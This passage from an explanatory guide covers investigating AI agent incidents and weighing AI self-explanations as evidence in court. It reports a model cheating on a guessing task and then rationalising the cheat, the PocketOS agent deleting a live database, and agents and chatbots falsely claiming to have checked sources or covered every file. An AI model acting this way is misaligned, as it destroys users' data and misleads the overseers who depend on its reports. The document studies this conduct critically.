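This does not rule out knowing disobedience. The model may have recognised the choice as a test or failed to see that a narrow review would protect it. It may also have known that it was disobeying but been unwilling to hide it, like an employee who leaves early without falsifying her timesheet. In some of its reasoning, it described its own approach as more proper than the user's, which suggests that it had noticed a difference. *Model Incrimination* therefore presents its case against knowing disobedience with limited confidence, as an absence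 of evidence.

### The same act in the first and third person

Another of Aditya and Gerson's experiments compared a model's judgement of its own act with its judgement of the same act described in the third person. Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024 with at most 15 guesses. After each wrong guess, a program told it whether the number was higher or lower, but this hint was correct only 70% of the time. The program's code showed which file contained the number, and the model opened that file in 76.8% of runs.

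When the researchers asked the model afterwards whether reading the file had been a legitimate solution, it said yes about 80% of the time, but it never said yes when they asked in the third person. They see this as a sign that the model rationalised its conduct. A simpler explanation may be that the model's own arguments for cheating were still in its context and it continued from them. If the third-person question left those arguments out, the gap may come from the difference in context and be only weak evidence that the model wanted to excuse itself.

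In either case, an investigator should not take the model's own verdict of "legitimate" as evidence that it saw nothing wrong at the time. Its chain of thought is better evidence, and it often included the phrase "But maybe we can cheat". The comparison test also shows that most of the cheating depended on how hard it was to do the task honestly. When the researchers made the program's answers more reliable, the model cheated less, and with perfect answers it cheated in only 8.1% of runs.

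The two ways of asking sometimes agree. In the funding experiment, Kimi K2.5 ranked human rights highest whether the question was in the first or the third person.

### What can mislead a comparison

An edit can change more than the investigator intends. Tracking vehicles instead of the Rohingya makes a company less objectionable, but it also reduces the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity, so part of the 30-point drop may not be due to ethics. The edit may also have removed too little, since the model still cited ethics in 26% of its notes. These errors would bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from the total which was larger.

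Some results are hard to explain. Aditya and Gerson wrote another version of the story in which a government used the product to move people off their land. A general statement that the operations were lawful cut disclosure from 62% to 33%. A statement that cited particular laws cut it only to 46%, although one might expect it to be more convincing. The researchers do not know why it had less effect.

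Strong motives can also hide weaker ones. At first, moving the company's client from Myanmar to Sweden only lowered disclosure from 65% to 59%. After the researchers removed several other reasons to disclose, the same change lowered it from 19% to 3%. An investigator who had made only the first comparison would have concluded that the country was irrelevant. A thorough test would cover every combination of factors, which takes 32 versions for just five factors that can each be present or absent. Employment law has a similar difficulty with mixed motives. Since 1991, a worker has been able to prove a violation by showing that race was one motivating factor, even if the employer had others.

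The model may recognise that someone is testing it. Kimi K2.5 said so in fewer than 10% of the funding runs. It behaved almost identically in the rest, but the researchers still excluded the runs where it mentioned a test. They distinguish between noticing that a scenario looks artificial and working out what the test is for, and only the second gives a model a clear way to adjust its answers. Their check would also miss cases where a model recognises a test without writing this down. This is less of a problem with real incidents, at least until the investigator reruns them.

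A deeper objection is that "motive" may be the wrong word for what happens in a language model. One mechanism could drive an action while another represents it as wrong, and neither has to be a reason in the human sense. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's way around this, which he called the intentional stance, is to treat a system as having beliefs and aims if doing so helps us predict what it will do. On this view, "it avoids work" is a reasonable description of Kimi K2 Thinking if the model also takes shortcuts on other tedious tasks. That would not show that the model finds them tedious. An investigator who only needs to predict or prevent the conduct can leave that question open, though a court that wants to assign blame cannot set it aside so easily.

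### Testing the reasons for a deletion

After an incident, an investigator with the transcript and a safe copy of the system could test its stated motives directly. The PocketOS agent gave two motives that she could test this way.

| Stated motive | Change before the rerun | Expected result if the motive is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| To fix the mismatch | Correct the login details, so that nothing needs fixing | The agent stops deleting the volume |
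| It guessed that only staging would be affected | Add a note that the live system uses the same volume | The agent stops, or asks first |

The second test is weaker than it looks. If the agent stops deleting when it sees the note, that shows only that it responds to a warning. It may have had no belief about the live system on the day. The result would be stronger evidence if the agent kept deleting, because mistaking the live system for staging could not explain its conduct.

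The number of reruns also matters. Suppose the agent deletes the volume in 5% of runs from the original starting point. If the investigator corrects the login details and sees no deletions in 20 runs, she has learned little, because 20 runs with the original details would also show no deletions 36% of the time. With 100 runs, that chance falls to 0.6%.

She should be ready to find that the evidence does not settle the matter. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) describes a method that allows for this result. The method generates alternative versions of an event and scores how far the agent's choices favoured the outcome. A score above an upper threshold is evidence that the agent intended the outcome, and a score below a lower threshold is evidence against it. If the score falls between the two, or the agent had too little influence over the outcome,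 the method returns no finding.

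## Decide whether a court can use a machine's statement about itself

A company's investigator can read an agent's explanation at any time, but a jury can see it only if a judge admits it. Suppose a car rental firm sues PocketOS over lost bookings and wants to read the agent's confession to the jury. If an employee had written the confession, the judge could apply settled rules, but most of those rules assume that the speaker is a person.

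### What courts ask of a human witness

An ordinary witness in an American court must have personal knowledge of what she describes, meaning that she had access to the facts. She also swears to tell the truth, the other side's lawyer cross-examines her, the jury watches her answer, and a prosecutor can charge her with perjury if she lies.

| Safeguard | Nearest counterpart for an AI system |
|---|---|
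| Oath | An instruction to answer truthfully, which creates no duty. Training that rewards honest reports comes closer |
| Cross-examination | Questions to a saved copy of the model, and reruns with changed facts |
| Observation by the jury | None of any use |
| Liability for perjury | None for the model, though a court can punish a person who knowingly offers its false output |

A lawyer could question a model in court, but ordinary cross-examination would test it badly, because a model that changes its answer under pressure may have been right the first time. The lawyer would learn more by rerunning the model before trial with one fact changed. However, the company that holds the model and the transcript may not want to hand them over.

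### Why the hearsay rule leaves machines out

The hearsay rule keeps out many statements whose speaker can't be cross-examined. Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines a statement as an assertion by a person, so courts generally hold that a machine's output is not hearsay, even when it looks like an assertion.

*Machine Testimony* (2017), by the law professor Andrea Roth, begins with the case of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, whom border officers arrested in 2003 for re-entering the United States illegally. He said he had still been in Mexico. An officer testified that she had typed the coordinates from a GPS device into Google Earth, which placed a digital tack north of the border. The appeals court accepted that the tack would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had put it there by hand, but held that the hearsay rule did not apply because a program had placed it.

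Courts have extended this reasoning to newer systems. In *Malia LLC v. State Farm* (2025), an insurer relied on a wind report from a system that combined storm models, radar data and artificial intelligence. A federal court in Tennessee rejected the policyholder's argument that the report was hearsay. internetcases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?* warns against reading such decisions too broadly. If a user types in factual claims and the program rewrites them, a court may still treat the result as the user's own statement. An agent's explanation can mix machine output with its owner's statements if the owner's question supplied part of the answer.

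In the abstract of a forthcoming article, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would normally keep it out.

### Roth's case for testing machines like witnesses

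Lawyers distrust hearsay because an absent speaker may be insincere, unclear, forgetful or mistaken about what he saw. Roth argues that machines have comparable weaknesses, which she calls black box dangers:

- Falsehood by design: Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions during tests. A machine can also learn to mislead, as robots did in an experiment where they came to hide the location of food from one another.
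- Inarticulateness: a thermometer in front of an air-conditioning duct gives a correct reading that misleads anyone who takes it for the temperature of the room.
- Analytical error: a coding mistake in DNA software in Queensland changed the match statistics in several criminal cases.

Some defendants have argued that the programmer is the real speaker and should therefore have to testify. Roth replies that someone who designs a machine to record events has not witnessed those events. Her reply is even stronger for a language model, since no engineer at Anthropic chose the words of the PocketOS confession. Roth also answers the objection that machines do not think. She says courts should ask whether jurors will draw wrong conclusions if they cannot test the source, which does not depend on whether the source has a mind.

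She proposes safeguards at each stage of a case. Developers would follow set protocols for designing and testing machines. Before trial, the other side could test the machine with different inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert, and could obtain its earlier outputs and sometimes its source code. Judges would examine the software as well as the method behind it. At trial, a lawyer could challenge the machine with its inconsistent outputs or with evidence that its makers were biased, and might be able to question the people who designed or operated it. For some machines, the judge would caution the jury or require corroboration, as some courts do for accomplice testimony.

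Roth wrote before chatbots could discuss their own conduct, and her examples are mostly tools such as breath tests and DNA software. Of her proposals, access before trial suits an AI agent best, because it would allow the reruns that a comparison test requires. Source code would help less, because a language model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of trained numbers, which lawyers cannot read as they might read the instructions in a breath tester.

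Roth and Bellin disagree about the remedy. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by artificial intelligence and use the existing exceptions to determine which of them a jury may hear. Roth rejects a broad rule of exclusion, arguing that the hearsay rule was built around the oath, physical confrontation and cross-examination, and that courts turned to machines partly because people are so often wrong.

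The hearsay exceptions pose a problem for Bellin's approach. The Haub Advocacy Blog notes that courts admit an excited utterance because a startled person has little chance to invent a story, and an AI system does not get startled. The exception for statements against interest doesn't fit either, because an agent has no money or liberty to lose. Under Bellin's definition, a court would probably exclude an agent's explanation if a party offered it as true, unless it counted as the company's own statement.

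### The reply that existing rules are enough

The U.S. Department of Justice has opposed a new rule for AI evidence. In a 13-page letter described in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, it argued that the rule would serve little purpose because existing rules already apply. A party must authenticate an exhibit by showing that it is what the party claims. Rule 702 requires an expert to use reliable methods, including any AI tool she relies on. In Becker's *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), a Florida lawyer adds that AI output is not testimony and expresses no human opinion.

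Bellin thinks the rules are mostly adequate when an expert presents the output. They are much less adequate when an ordinary witness does. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Judge Jesse Furman (2026) gives the example of a person who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. An owner who reads out his AI agent's confession is in the same position. He can truthfully testify that the words appeared on his screen, but cross-examining him will reveal nothing about how the model produced them.

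### Rule 901(b)(9)

Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate an item with evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result". Roth traces the rule to 1968, when its drafters wanted to accommodate computerised business records. Despite the wording, she does not regard it as a real requirement of accuracy. To authenticate an item, a party need only satisfy the judge that a reasonable jury could find that the item is what the party says it is.

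Rule 901(b)(9) works well for a harness's log. An engineer can describe how the software records each command and show that its records match what happened on a test machine. She can't do the same for an agent's statements about its motives, because nobody knows how often they are wrong. A party that wants to prove only that the agent wrote the confession doesn't need the rule. Someone who saw the text appear can usually authenticate it, but that doesn't establish whether the confession is accurate.

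### Proposed Rule 707

Furman chairs the federal committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules. The committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reprints that version. The rule would have applied Rule 702's reliability tests to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if the same evidence would be expert testimony coming from a witness. It exempted simple scientific instruments. The aim was to stop parties from avoiding those tests by leaving the expert out.

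The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings on proposed Rule of Evidence 707 and received more than 70 written comments. A lawyers' association feared the rule would cover location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Others worried that poorer litigants could not afford technical experts. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the wording would let in more unreliable evidence.

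Some commenters thought it was too early for any rule. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

In May 2026 the committee settled on a revised draft, which Furman's report prints in full. The draft covers products of "artificial intelligence" rather than those of machines in general. The party offering such evidence must show that the evidence will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable use of those methods in the case. This ordinarily requires an expert, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party must also give the other side reasonable notice.

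The committee did not send this draft out for a second round of comment. Any version was then more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). On 15 October the committee heard from panels of experts in Boston, who struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software (Baker Botts, *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes*, 2026). By early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

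Even if the revised draft of Rule 707 became law, it might not cover an agent's explanation of its own act. The rule would apply only where a human giving the same evidence would have to qualify as an expert. An employee who says "I deleted the volume to fix the mismatch" is an ordinary witness describing her own conduct. If a judge treats the agent's explanation like hers, the rule would not apply.

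But only an engineer analysing the software could testify about why a language model ran a command, and she would need to meet the standard for experts. On that comparison, the rule applies. This reading fits the rule's purpose better, because otherwise a party could avoid the reliability tests by having the model explain itself in the first person. Under this reading, the agent's claim about its motive would probably fail. In its draft note, the committee tells judges to ask whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output.

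### What ChatGPT told the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued an airline, claiming that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. The airline said he had sued too late. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for helpful precedents, and a colleague signed and filed a brief that cited several cases ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find those cases.

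Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of these cases, *Varghese*, was real, and it answered that it was. When he asked for its source, it apologised for any confusion and wrote that it had double-checked and found the case in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. He asked whether the other cases were fake, and it replied that they too were real and in reputable databases.

ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked was a self-report, and almost certainly false, since ChatGPT is very unlikely to have had access to either database. Schwartz could have tested the claim with one search. He told the court that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable.

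In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel gave that assurance no weight as proof that the cases existed. He wrote that lawyers may use a reliable AI tool but remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He found that Schwartz was aware of a high probability that two of the cases did not exist and had avoided finding out. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

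### What Copilot told the judge in *Matter of Weber*

*Matter of Weber* (2024) was a dispute over a family trust in Saratoga County, New York. An expert witness had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check his damages calculation. He could not remember what he had asked it, or explain how it worked or which sources it had used.

Judge Jonathan Schopf tried Copilot himself, asking it what $250,000 invested in a certain fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. Copilot gave a different answer on each of three court computers, ranging from about $948,000 to $951,000.

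He then asked Copilot whether it was accurate, whether it was reliable, and whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. It replied that it aimed to be accurate but was only as good as its sources, and that experts should verify its calculations before they were used in court. The judge took these answers as a sign that Copilot's developers recognised the need for human supervision. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the court should then hold a hearing on whether experts generally accept the method, which is New York's usual test for scientific evidence. He also rejected the expert's damages figures, for several reasons besides the use of Copilot.

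The three calculations were much better evidence than Copilot's answers about its own reliability. They showed directly that it gave different results for the same sum, though the spread was only about 0.3%. Copilot was probably trained to advise users to verify everything, and would probably have said so even if all three figures had matched.

Copilot gave a cautious answer and ChatGPT a reassuring one, but neither court had reason to think the program had examined itself before replying. Copilot's advice was sound because it holds for any chatbot.

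### Offering an explanation as proof of what it says

The rental firm suing PocketOS might offer the agent's statement to prove that the agent guessed and did not check. This use, the one that troubles Roth and Bellin, depends entirely on whether the statement is true. The hearsay rule probably does not block it. A judge can still exclude the statement under Rule 403 if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. She would have good reason to exclude the claims about motive, because models have shown little access to their own reasons. The firm can offer the logs instead of the agent's claims about its conduct.

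*Malia* let a party use an AI-assisted report for its content, but the report was about wind, not about the system that produced it. In testimony that U.S. Courts (2026) published for a January hearing, one witness reported finding no attempt in existing case law to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert, though this was a single person's search and is now most of a year old.

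### Offering it as proof that the system wrote those words

A party can also offer a statement without claiming that it is true. Roth's simplest example is a printout offered only to show that the printer had ink. Schwartz's exchange with ChatGPT was evidence of this kind, because it showed what he had been told and what he suspected. Jason Lemkin could offer the Replit agent's false claim that a rollback was impossible to explain why he at first believed his data was gone. A customer suing the maker of a coding agent might offer a hundred of the agent's false reports to show that the product misleads its users.

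The party has to prove only that the system produced the words, not that the system could know its own conduct and motives or that it described them honestly. Jurors may still treat the words as true, even if the judge instructs them not to, because a statement like "I violated every principle" is hard to forget.

### Offering it as an admission by the company

Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when the other side offers it against that party. The rule also covers statements by the party's agent or employee about matters within the job, and it does not require the speaker to have personal knowledge. If an AI agent's explanation counted as a company's statement, a jury could hear it even if no one had shown that it was based on knowledge of why the agent acted.

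The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), however, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so an "AI agent" is not an agent in the legal sense. Roth still allows that a court might, out of fairness, attribute a machine's output to its programmer under a doctrine like the one for admissions. The judge in *Weber* came close to this when he read Copilot's cautions as the view of its developers, but he did not rule that Microsoft had admitted anything.

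In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares, rejecting the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case concerned what a company owes a customer who relied on its chatbot, and it does not establish that a model's account of its own motives is an admission. It is unclear whether any court in 2025 or 2026 ruled on treating such an account as an admission, or on an agent's explanation offered only to show that the system wrote it.

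A court that accepted the idea would have to decide whose admission the PocketOS confession was. Anthropic trained the model, Cursor supplied the tool, and PocketOS ran the agent. Crane published the confession as evidence against his suppliers, but because his company ran the agent, his customers would have the best argument for using the confession against him.

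## Work out the weight and write the finding

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a statement supports a claim, but it is not the probability that the claim is true. That probability also depends on the other evidence. A rule named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman, combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare the chance that the claim is true with the chance that it is false, on all the evidence except the statement. The posterior odds make the same comparison after the investigator has added the statement. If H is the claim and E is the statement, the rule in symbols is:

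P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(E | H) is the probability that the source makes the statement given that the claim is true.

### A confession in numbers

Here is an example with invented figures. The other evidence gives a suspect a 10% chance of being the burglar, or odds of 1 to 9. Under the kind of questioning he faced, a guilty suspect confesses with probability 0.4 and an innocent one with probability 0.02, so the likelihood ratio for a confession is 0.4 ÷ 0.02 = 20. If he confesses, the posterior odds are 20 to 9, a probability of 20/29, or about 69%.

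Among 1,000 such suspects, 100 are guilty and 900 are innocent. Forty of the guilty and 18 of the innocent confess, so 40 of the 58 confessions are true, and a suspect who confesses has a 31% chance of being innocent. A juror who hears that only 2% of innocent suspects confess may take 2% to be the chance that this one is innocent, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

Suppose that harsh questioning raises an innocent suspect's probability of confessing from 0.02 to 0.1. The ratio falls to 4, the posterior odds are 4 to 9, and the probability of guilt is 31%. Harsh questioning usually makes guilty people confess more often too, as it did in the cheating experiment. If it doubled a guilty suspect's probability of confessing to 0.8, the ratio would be 8 and the probability of guilt 47%, compared with 69% from milder questioning.

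The starting point matters as much as the questioning:

| Chance of guilt before the confession | After a confession with a ratio of 20 | After a confession with a ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 4% |
| 10% | 69% | 31% |
| 50% | 95% | 80% |

Police who question everyone in a neighbourhood will collect less reliable confessions than police who question only people they already have evidence against. The investigator must also avoid counting evidence twice. If the police arrested the suspect because a neighbour saw his van, the prior odds already include that sighting, and the investigator cannot use it again to corroborate the confession.

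### An agent's claim to have read everything

OverclaimBench compared agents' reports on file reviews with their transcripts. Of 1,140 reviews, 366 were complete, meaning only that the agent had seen at least one line unique to each file. The other 774 were incomplete, and in 409 of them (53%) the agent claimed to have covered everything.

Smyth and colleagues did not count how many of the complete reviews made the same claim. If all of them did, which is the most favourable assumption, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.53, or about 1.9, and the claim raises the probability of a complete review from 32% to about 47%. Even then, a reader who believed every claim of full coverage would have been wrong more than half the time.

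The pooled figure conceals large differences between models. The last two columns make the same favourable assumption.

| Model | Complete reviews | Incomplete reviews that claimed full coverage | Highest possible ratio | Highest possible chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models | 366 of 1,140 | 409 of 774 | 1.9 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 of 100 | 48 of 75 | 1.6 | 34% |
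| Claude Opus 5 | 39 of 100 | 36 of 61 | 1.7 | 52% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 of 100 | 8 of 82 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 40 | 22 of 40 | – | 0% |

Grok-4.6 looks by far the most believable because it rarely claimed full coverage when it had not finished a review. But it may also have often omitted that claim when it had finished. If it made the claim in only half of its complete reviews, its ratio would be about 5 and the chance that its claim was true would fall to 53%.

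One added instruction can change the result as much as a different model. In the experiment that required or forbade subagents, agents working alone completed 258 of 600 reviews and falsely claimed full coverage in 207. With subagents, they completed 405 of 600 and falsely claimed full coverage in 98. The highest possible chance that a claim of full coverage was true rose from 55% to 81%. The likelihood ratio rose only from 1.7 to 2.0, so most of the improvement came from the larger number of complete reviews, which raised the prior odds.

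For the same reason, nobody should apply the 47% to other work, because it comes from deliberately demanding tasks. An agent with ten short files to read may nearly always read them all, so its claim to have done so would nearly always be true, even if the claim carried no weight. A company that wants a figure for its own agent should take a sample of past jobs and count how often the agent claimed full coverage in the complete jobs and in the incomplete ones. It cannot do this for motives, so an investigator who puts a number on "I did it to fix the mismatch" is guessing both halves of the ratio.

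### When a second piece of evidence adds nothing

An investigator with two pieces of evidence can multiply the prior odds by both likelihood ratios, but the second ratio has to take the first piece into account. If the first piece is a confession, she should ask how probable the second piece is given that a guilty suspect has confessed, and how probable it is given that an innocent one has.

The next table continues the burglary example from 69%, again with invented figures.

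| What happens after the confession | Probability if guilty | Probability if innocent | Ratio | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He repeats the confession to a second officer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 69% |
| He repeats a detail that the detective gave him | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 69% |
| He leads the police to stolen goods they had not found | 0.5 | 0.005 | 100 | 99.6% |

If the investigator treated the second confession as new evidence with its own ratio of 20, she would get 98%. Her arithmetic would be correct, but the figure would be too high, because an innocent man who has already given in to one officer will probably say the same to the next.

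The same mistake is even easier to make with a language model, because asking again takes so little effort. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged each incomplete OverclaimBench review eight times, its verdicts usually agreed, but that consistency doesn't show they were right. If each verdict had a ratio of 5, eight independent verdicts would have a combined ratio of 390,625. Eight verdicts from one model reading the same text are worth little more than the first. A model from another company would be somewhat more independent, though it probably learned from much of the same writing.

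### Objections to numbers in court

Courts have good reason to be wary of this kind of arithmetic. In *People v. Collins* (1968), witnesses to a robbery described a blonde woman with a ponytail who left in a yellow car with a Black man who had a beard and a moustache. The prosecutor suggested probabilities for six features, such as 1 in 10 for a yellow car and 1 in 4 for a man with a moustache. He multiplied them and told the jury that only one couple in 12 million would match. The California Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The prosecutor had offered no evidence for the figures, and the features were not independent, since most men with beards also have moustaches.

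The law professor Laurence Tribe made a broader case against such methods in "Trial by Mathematics" (1971). He argued that jurors would give too much weight to evidence with a number attached and neglect evidence without one, such as a witness's grudge. He also thought it wrong to ask a juror for prior odds of guilt when the law requires her to presume innocence. In *R v Adams* (1996), a defence expert had taken an English jury through Bayes' rule step by step. The Court of Appeal disapproved, saying the method distracted jurors from their proper task.

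The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen objected that a high probability may not be enough to justify a verdict. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), he imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. A spectator chosen at random is slightly more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, yet it seems unjust to make him pay on that evidence alone. For similar reasons, an investigator should read an agent's transcript rather than find that it skipped files merely because agents in one benchmark skipped them 68% of the time.

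Defenders of Bayes' rule reply that people who avoid numbers still make the same assumptions without stating them. A detective who calls a confession overwhelming evidence assumes that innocent people hardly ever confess to her. If she writes down the chance of that as 0.02, the defence can ask where she got the number. Nobody knows how often innocent suspects confess, so she may have no good answer, but trying to give one will have shown her a weakness in her case.

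This reply is convincing for an investigator's working notes, where she can try a range of figures and see whether the conclusion changes. In the burglary example, even a civil finding would depend on whether 0.02 or 0.1 is the right figure for innocent suspects. Telling a jury that guilt is 69% probable is much harder to defend. DNA experts can measure how common a genetic profile is, but nobody has comparable measurements for confessions. Even with those measurements, many DNA experts report a likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to the court.

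### Grading a source from A to F

Intelligence services usually grade reports with letters and numbers instead of calculating odds. The British Admiralty's intelligence division developed the best-known system during the Second World War, and defence and security organisations have used it widely since the 1940s, as Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) note. The person who receives a report gives it a letter for the source and a number for the information. The US Army used these labels in the 1970s:

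| Source | | Information | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

An F means that the source has no known record, which is common with people who come forward for the first time, so it is not a worse grade than an E. The letter is supposed to reflect how often the source has been right before, and the number how well the report fits everything else the analyst knows. The two should be independent, so a reliable source can receive an A5 for an improbable report.

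In practice, people seldom separate the two ratings. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, describes an earlier army field exercise in which 87% of the ratings were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone made up 74%. In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course differed from their instructors' answer about 15% of the time on the letter and 49% on the number. A flow chart of simple questions did not help them.

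Samet then tested how 37 army captains understood the grades. He asked them which of two reports with different grades was more likely to be true, and what probability they would assign to each grade. About a quarter treated the letter and the number as independent, and the rest treated them as closely linked. The number influenced their judgement of a report's truth much more than the letter did. Each captain was fairly consistent in the probabilities he assigned, but these varied widely between captains. One officer could therefore write "probably true" and another could read it as a quite different probability.

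In 2023 David Mandel and colleagues reported that intelligence analysts who judged the same item twice were less consistent when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5 or E1, than when the two grades agreed. A separate grade for the source ought to be most useful when the two conflict.

Samet suggested replacing both grades with a single probability that the report is true, based on all the evidence, including the source's record. That would remove the ambiguity, but a reader could no longer tell whether a low number reflected a poor source or an unlikely story. Samet also pointed out that several sources may confirm one another on something highly improbable, so the top grade for information needs care too.

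The letter grade covers both a source's access to the information and its honesty. British police now use a scheme that partly separates the two. An officer grades the source as reliable, untested or not reliable, then records whether the source knows the information directly or heard it from someone else. Each claim in an AI agent's statement also needs its own grade. An investigator might give the agent's list of commands a 1 after checking it against the log, and its explanation a 6.

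### Curveball

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who said that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. He claimed to have worked on the project and to have been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a US presidential commission's 2005 report, examines how his story came to be believed.

The Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that Germany's intelligence service controlled Curveball and passed what he said to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The DIA sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Its officials did not try to establish whether he was truthful. They considered themselves a conduit and left that question to the analysts who read the reports.

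The analysts had never met Curveball. They could check whether his story was consistent and technically possible, and it was. American contractors confirmed that his design for a mobile laboratory would work, but a skilled engineer can describe a workable design for something nobody has built.

In October 2002 the intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Their estimate cited several sources for its claim about mobile laboratories. These were Curveball and three others, who had each supplied one report. Five months before the estimate, the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned that one of the three was a fabricator, but it had not recalled his report, so analysts used it again. Another of the three withdrew his story in 2003. The commission remarked that frequent reports on a subject in the president's daily briefings seemed to confirm one another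 even when they all came from one source.

At a meeting in December 2002, a CIA officer who doubted Curveball argued with an analyst who believed him. The analyst relied on the detail and technical accuracy of Curveball's reports and on support from another source. The officer replied that the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to the site, not that he knew of any weapons work there. An engineer who had visited the site and made up the weapons work could have described the buildings just as well. The accurate description was therefore about equally likely whether the weapons claim was true or false, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1. The officer also noted that his reports had improved over time and declined after he was allowed to stay in the country where he was living.

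Satellite images contradicted him, showing a wall across the path he said the mobile laboratories used. Analysts set this aside, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. A CIA memorandum similarly cited years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden. This inference violates Bayes' rule. If finding a laboratory would have made the story more probable, failing to find one after a serious search must make it less probable, though perhaps only slightly if the Iraqis were good at hiding things.

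Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims in his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The commission found no evidence that CIA leaders had told Powell of the doubts. According to the Los Angeles Times article *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, the White House also ignored evidence UN inspectors gathered shortly before the war that disproved the story.

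After the invasion, investigators could check what Curveball had said about himself. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began. The supposed designers of the laboratories had never heard of him. Travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time of the accident he said he had witnessed. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The agency concluded that he had made up his reports, probably to gain permanent asylum, and withdrew them that May.

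Investigators could not have obtained most of this evidence while Saddam Hussein was in power. But the agencies had the satellite images in 2001 and could have said openly that their case depended on one man. The estimate called him "credible", which apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible. In the Admiralty system, an honest grade for him would have been F. *Case Study* questions whether the agencies should have based so broad a conclusion on one source they had never met, even if they had had no reason to doubt him.

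### A finding on the PocketOS statement

A written finding should show the reader which claims have support apart from the source. The writer must keep the words "the agent wrote that" with a claim until other evidence supports it, and it is easy to drop them. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the PocketOS agent's statement and then states as fact that Cursor "simply opted to ignore" its safeguards. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* was more careful and warned readers that some details came from the chatbot itself.

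The model finding below is based on the public evidence. An investigator with access to the company's records could say more.

1. The questions are whether an AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database on 24 April 2026, and why. The standard of proof is the civil one, more likely than not. The investigator had the founder's post, the published account by the cloud provider, Railway, and the agent's statement as the founder printed it. She did not have Railway's server log or Cursor's transcript.

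2. Railway says, against its own interest, that its server received a valid deletion command and carried it out, and that it later restored the data. The investigator finds it highly probable that a deletion command put the live database out of use. Railway cannot tell who or what sent the command. The founder, Crane, says that the agent sent the command, and the investigator has found no competing account. She finds it more likely than not that the agent did so.

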